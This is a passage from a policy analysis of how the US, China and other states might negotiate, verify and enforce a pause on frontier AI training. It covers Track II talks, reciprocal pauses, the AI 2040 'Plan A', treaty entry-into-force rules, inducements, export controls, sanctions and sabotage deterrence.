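*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a more modest dialogue, in which the two governments would exchange technical practices without negotiating or discussing export controls. A narrow agenda is easier to sustain, but it can't lead to a pause unless the two governments later widen it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* expects the process to take at least one to two years and produce several overlapping arrangements rather than a single treaty. It also notes that China has no agency with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI, so American testers may not have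 a counterpart who can make commitments.

### What unofficial talks have contributed

Scholars and former officials can discuss ideas that their governments aren't ready to endorse. Diplomats call this *Track II*. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held such talks on AI and security since October 2019, with 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the talks' survival to mutual interest rather than trust.

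In September 2026 two participants, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, published proposals that the press described as nuclear-style safeguards. The Straits Times' account, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, mentions no limit on training and no inspection body like the IAEA, although the phrase suggests one. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a ban on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons.

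Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because otherwise the two countries could use the same words for different levels of autonomy. A pause would need equally careful definitions of "training run" and "frontier research". The hotline may be less useful than he hopes. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials didn't answer American calls during the 2023 balloon incident, and that lower-ranking officers can't respond until the leadership has decided what to say.

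Neither government has publicly endorsed these proposals. In November, Bessent described a similar understanding between Trump and Xi about human involvement in military decisions, but there is no public evidence that the experts' work led to it.

One idea from the Tsinghua side also shows, on a small scale, how an agreement could take in more states. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, suggests that China and the United States persuade Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, then take it to the UN. He insists that this would not create a "G2" in which two powers govern everyone else. Britain and France could adopt the principle easily, but a pause would require much more of the states that joined later.

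Other unofficial contacts come closer to monitoring. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, co-chairs a back-channel that both governments have used. He has proposed monitoring AI agents in real time to prevent attacks, according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. This would cover finished systems but would not reveal a training run. The paper by Shih and colleagues is more directly useful for a pause because it explores how to turn a general goal into a specific claim that the other country can check.

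### Two national pauses, each conditional on the other

The United States and China could also pause without signing anything. Each government would order its own companies to stop on condition that the other did the same, and its order would lapse if the other country resumed. The United States and the Soviet Union arranged nuclear cuts without a treaty in 1991. That September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons and called on the Soviet Union to follow. Mikhail Gorbachev announced matching cuts eight days later. The two countries took thousands of weapons out of service without inspectors, although Washington later accused Russia of breaking some of its promises.

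A conditional order would answer one of Bessent's objections. On 8 September 2026 he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by the Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank that wants the administration to raise pacing with Beijing. Under such an order, American companies would stop only if Chinese ones did, so the United States would lose nothing if China refused.

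Suppose Washington offers to halt all training runs above 10^26 FLOP for 90 days, starting on a set date, if Beijing announces the same by then. Satellites can largely check compliance with a limit of that size. China is about four to seven months behind the United States in AI. If China cheated for the whole period and kept up its earlier pace, it would still be one to four months behind at the end. If the United States cheated, China would be seven to ten months behind. Either would be a serious loss for the side that complied, but China could not overtake the United States in 90 days.

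A second 90 days would be riskier for the United States, because on the lower estimate China could then take the lead by cheating, so the governments would need to use the first 90 days to set up better checks. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) similarly argues that countries can pause by themselves now but can't be expected to do so for long unless others join.

Informal pauses also leave a lot undefined. The orders would have to cover training runs in progress, or companies would rush to start new ones before the deadline. The governments would have no agreed way to decide whether a suspicious data centre was a breach, so one misunderstanding could end the pause. Both governments would probably need new domestic laws first.

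### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan uses, has published the most detailed route to a pause. Its *AI 2040* recommends "Plan A" in the form of a scenario, which is explicitly not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without an agreement, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

The two governments reach an agreement in 2029. AI then improves until it is about as capable as top human experts, and development pauses in 2035. Researchers work on safety during the pause, and development resumes in 2040 and continues to superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, told Semafor that project members are "not exactly de-growthers" but that people have to avoid the risks of AI to enjoy its benefits.

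Under the plan described in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, each country would move its AI chips to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", that the other could audit. Research would be open to both governments. Regulators would try to make most progress come from larger training runs instead of better algorithms, because algorithms spread easily, while large runs need equipment that inspectors can see.

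In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo proposes an agreement that would start with the United States and China, then take in every state with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. He does not propose a single global regulator. Bringing in states according to their influence over AI makes sense, because a chip supplier outside the agreement could undo much of what the United States and China had agreed.

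One critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that Plan A is only half of a deal. Plan A explains how the two governments would see each other's compute, and how each could destroy the other's if it accepted losing its own, but it has almost no procedures for making decisions together. This gap is serious because the governments would have to agree on when AI had reached the level of top experts, and later on whether to restart. MIRI's draft at least has a voting rule for such decisions.

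Plan A is also weak on verification. It seeks declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the project's own assessment lists core work on inspection and monitoring as not started or behind schedule. He also argues that the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring hardware. Even the undeclared 1% matters, because 1% of the 20.2 million frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count is about 200,000 chips, enough for six simultaneous 90-day runs of 10^26 FLOP each.

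The schedule may also be too late by the companies' estimates. IFP cites statements from OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders that AI could fully automate AI research by 2028, a year before Plan A's agreement. But waiting until 2029 would leave the decision to Trump's successor, who might be more willing to make a deal.

### Two governments, middle powers, or everyone

An agreement that starts with the United States and China would cover nearly all frontier training from the first day. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to bring in nearly all other states, including reluctant ones, through their influence and the benefits they could offer. But the other states would be joining an agreement that two governments had already written, and India and other BRICS members have said they don't want that.

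Middle powers could try to start without the great powers. The *Mine Ban Treaty* of 1997 began this way, with Canada leading and the United States, Russia and China staying out. More than 160 states joined, and the treaty greatly reduced the use and trade of landmines. But after Russia invaded Ukraine, five of Russia's neighbours decided they could no longer do without a weapon that Russia kept, and left the treaty in 2025 and 2026. An AI pause among middle powers would be even weaker, because the states doing the most dangerous work would be outside it.

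*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), from the University of Oxford, proposes that middle powers, which it calls "AI bridge powers", pool their computing to build competitive frontier models. It counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. These models would give the group bargaining power, but they would also make it another developer whose refusal could defeat a pause. A coalition that wanted a pause would do better to use the chip supply chain as leverage, since Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan control steps that both the United States and China need. But all four rely on American military protection, so they are unlikely to threaten to cut off the United States.

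Starting negotiations with all states at the UN would give an agreement the most legitimacy, but it would probably be the slowest route and might produce a text that the leading AI states ignore. In 2017, 122 states voted for the treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The most promising order is probably for the United States and China to settle the basic limits first, then show the draft to the four chip suppliers before signing it. Other governments could still negotiate over access, money and votes. They would have less influence than at the UN, but more than if they were handed a finished treaty.

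### When the agreement would take effect

A treaty's *entry-into-force* rule sets how many states, or which ones, must ratify it before it binds anyone. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states. Ratification took 20 months, and the treaty entered into force without France and China, which joined in 1992. The rule guaranteed that the three named states would take part, without giving any other state a veto.

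A percentage threshold can give one state more leverage than the drafters intended. To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change needed 55 parties, including industrialised countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to join, the protocol could not reach 55% without Russia, which had about 17%. Russia ratified in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization.

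A pause treaty could take effect when the United States and China ratified it, and it could let either of them leave early if the chip suppliers had not joined within a year. That exit option would put pressure on the suppliers to join, because they could not count on the two countries to keep pausing without them.

Another option is to set demanding conditions for an agreement to take effect but let each state waive them for itself, as the 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons in Latin America did. Most of the region was already bound by that treaty when it took effect for Argentina, Brazil and Chile in 1994. The leading AI states would probably not waive such conditions, but states without frontier developers could do so while giving up little.

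### What joining states could receive

The cheapest inducement to offer is access to existing AI services. A treaty could guarantee schools, hospitals and companies in member states the use of leading models at a set price. If a member broke the pause, the others could cut off its access the same day, so services are a safer inducement than chips. But a state that received only services would depend on American or Chinese companies, as BRICS leaders fear.

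Compute gives a state more independence but is riskier to share. Running at 40% of full speed, 1,000 H100s could complete a training run at MIRI's limit in about a month. The parties could instead offer time on chips in monitored data centres, some of them in the receiving countries. Local researchers could adapt models to their own languages there, and inspectors could check the work. Scher and colleagues mention security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses as possible benefits of joining.

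Money is the third kind of inducement. The Montreal Protocol's fund paid for new factories, so its donors could see what they had bought. An AI fund could pay for power supplies, training or medical research. Sharing the profits of future AI systems would be harder, because a pause delays those systems and poorer states would have to trust the states leading in AI to pay later.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows why other states might join an agreement that restricts them. Article IV promises states help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for renouncing nuclear weapons, and Article VI requires all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Nearly every state has joined, and few have built nuclear weapons since.

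Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their part of the bargain. The world has far fewer warheads than at the peak in the 1980s, but none of the five recognised nuclear powers has given up its arsenal, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads expired in February 2026. Article VI sets no date or number for disarmament, so it is difficult to prove that any one country has broken it. The nuclear powers can reply that they promised only to negotiate.

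Members also complain about who gets the technology. In 2008 the countries that export nuclear equipment lifted a rule that had largely barred them from selling it to India, although India had tested nuclear weapons and had never joined the treaty. India thus got one of the main benefits of membership without giving up its weapons.

A pause treaty would be fairer than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in one respect, because the leading states would have to obey the same limit on new training as everyone else, though they would keep their existing models and chips. To avoid the complaints made about Article VI of that treaty, a pause treaty should specify how much compute or money members will receive, and by what date. It should also reserve these benefits for members. The drafters would have to decide what happens if the compute or money arrives late. Letting poorer states resume training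 would make the promise credible, but a budget dispute in Washington could then weaken the pause. It would be better to give those states more votes, or to make the leading states give up some of their permitted compute.

### Export controls and sanctions

If a state refuses every offer, the members can stop selling it chips. International law generally lets each state decide what it exports, unless it has promised otherwise. World Trade Organization rules limit that freedom, but their exception for essential security interests would probably cover AI chips. Under a 2018 law, the US government also controls many chips made abroad with American technology. In MIRI's draft, all members would restrict exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members.

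Export controls take effect slowly and encourage smuggling. In a large country such as China, they also encourage domestic production. They carry little risk of war, but the target can retaliate by withholding its own exports, such as rare earths. If the United States and China enforced the controls together, few states could hurt them this way.

Sanctions go further, for example by freezing a company's foreign assets or cutting off its banks. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that an American trade embargo did not breach the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. But many developing countries consider sanctions unlawful unless the UN approves them. The Security Council can remove the doubt by ordering sanctions under Article 41 of the UN Charter.

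Sanctions often fail. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), a large American study, judged them at least partly successful in about a third of cases, and critics think that figure is too high. They tend to work better when the demands are modest. A government might agree under sanctions to admit inspectors to two data centres, but it is much less likely to abandon a programme it considers vital to its survival. Harsh sanctions can also convince a government that its rivals want to overthrow it, which makes inspections harder to accept.

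### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. This deterrence needs no treaty, since each state would hold back to avoid an attack.

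The threat of attack works only if rivals can detect a dangerous project in time and stop it. Large data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, but a developer can copy a finished model to another site in hours, so an attack has to come before training is done. This puts pressure on governments to attack early, when they know least about what the project is for. Unless they also agree on which projects justify an attack, ordinary commercial training could start a war.

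MIRI's draft contains a similar threat with more rules. Article XII would let a member use cyberattacks, seizures or military force against anyone, member or not, who is developing superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the member would first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and could not use the attack to take territory or change the target's government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

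These rules would make an attack less likely to cause a war among members, but they would not make it legal against a non-member. The UN Charter, which overrides any treaty that conflicts with it, forbids force except with the Security Council's approval or in self-defence. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The draft argues that AI develops so fast that self-defence may require acting first. Some states accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is far from an armed attack. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. A cyberattack that caused no physical damage might not count as force, though many governments would still consider it a violation of sovereignty.

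Scher and colleagues cite several attacks on nuclear programmes as precedents, including Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges in 2010. That sabotage did not end Iran's programme. Iran replaced the centrifuges and went on to enrich more uranium than before, and in June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Attacking a state with nuclear weapons, such as Russia or India, would be far more dangerous, and such a state might not believe a threat to bomb its data centres.

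### A refusing state with data centres but no chip factories

Suppose a wealthy state without nuclear weapons hosts 200,000 H100s, half of them owned by American companies. It refuses to join a pause led by the United States and China that sets a limit of 10^26 FLOP. The members first offer it guaranteed access to leading models, a vote on ending the pause, and the right to run existing models on all its chips. If membership is the obstacle, they could offer inspections without membership, like Taiwan's arrangement with the IAEA.

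If the state still refuses, the American government orders the American companies not to let anyone use their chips for forbidden training. The state's own 100,000 chips, running at 40% of full speed, could then match the estimated training compute of Grok 4 in about five months. The state could seize the companies' 100,000 chips and halve that time, but it would lose their engineers and probably most future foreign investment.

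The members also stop all sales of chips and spare parts. If the state's own stock would otherwise have doubled every six months, the rate Gan assumes, the total number of Grok 4-sized runs it could complete would be:

| Time since refusal | With no new chips | With chips doubling every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 2 years | 5 | 27 |
| 3 years | 7.6 | 115 |

The export controls only halve what the state can do in the first year, but by the third they cut it to a fifteenth. They would not prevent the first large training run, so the members need to find out quickly whether one is under way. Satellites can't show what the chips are running, so the members could ask the company that runs the site for power and network readings, and impose sanctions on it if it refused.

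The state would probably need much longer than five months to pass the frontier, because it has few experienced researchers. The members could make it harder for the state to hire more by forbidding their own citizens and companies to help it. They would have to do this anyway to stop a foreign developer from moving its work there.

If evidence of a forbidden training run emerged, the United States and China could take it to the Security Council. Unless Russia, France or Britain vetoed action, the Council could order the state responsible to stop, impose sanctions and, as a last resort, authorise force. Without Council approval, the agreement's members would have to choose between letting the run finish, raising their own limit, and launching an attack that would probably be illegal.

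An attack would do more lasting damage here than it did in Iran, because this state cannot make new chips, whereas Iran could build new centrifuges. But for the same reason, the members have less need to attack. As long as they keep the state from buying more chips and hiring experienced researchers, they can probably take several months to try sanctions and better offers.
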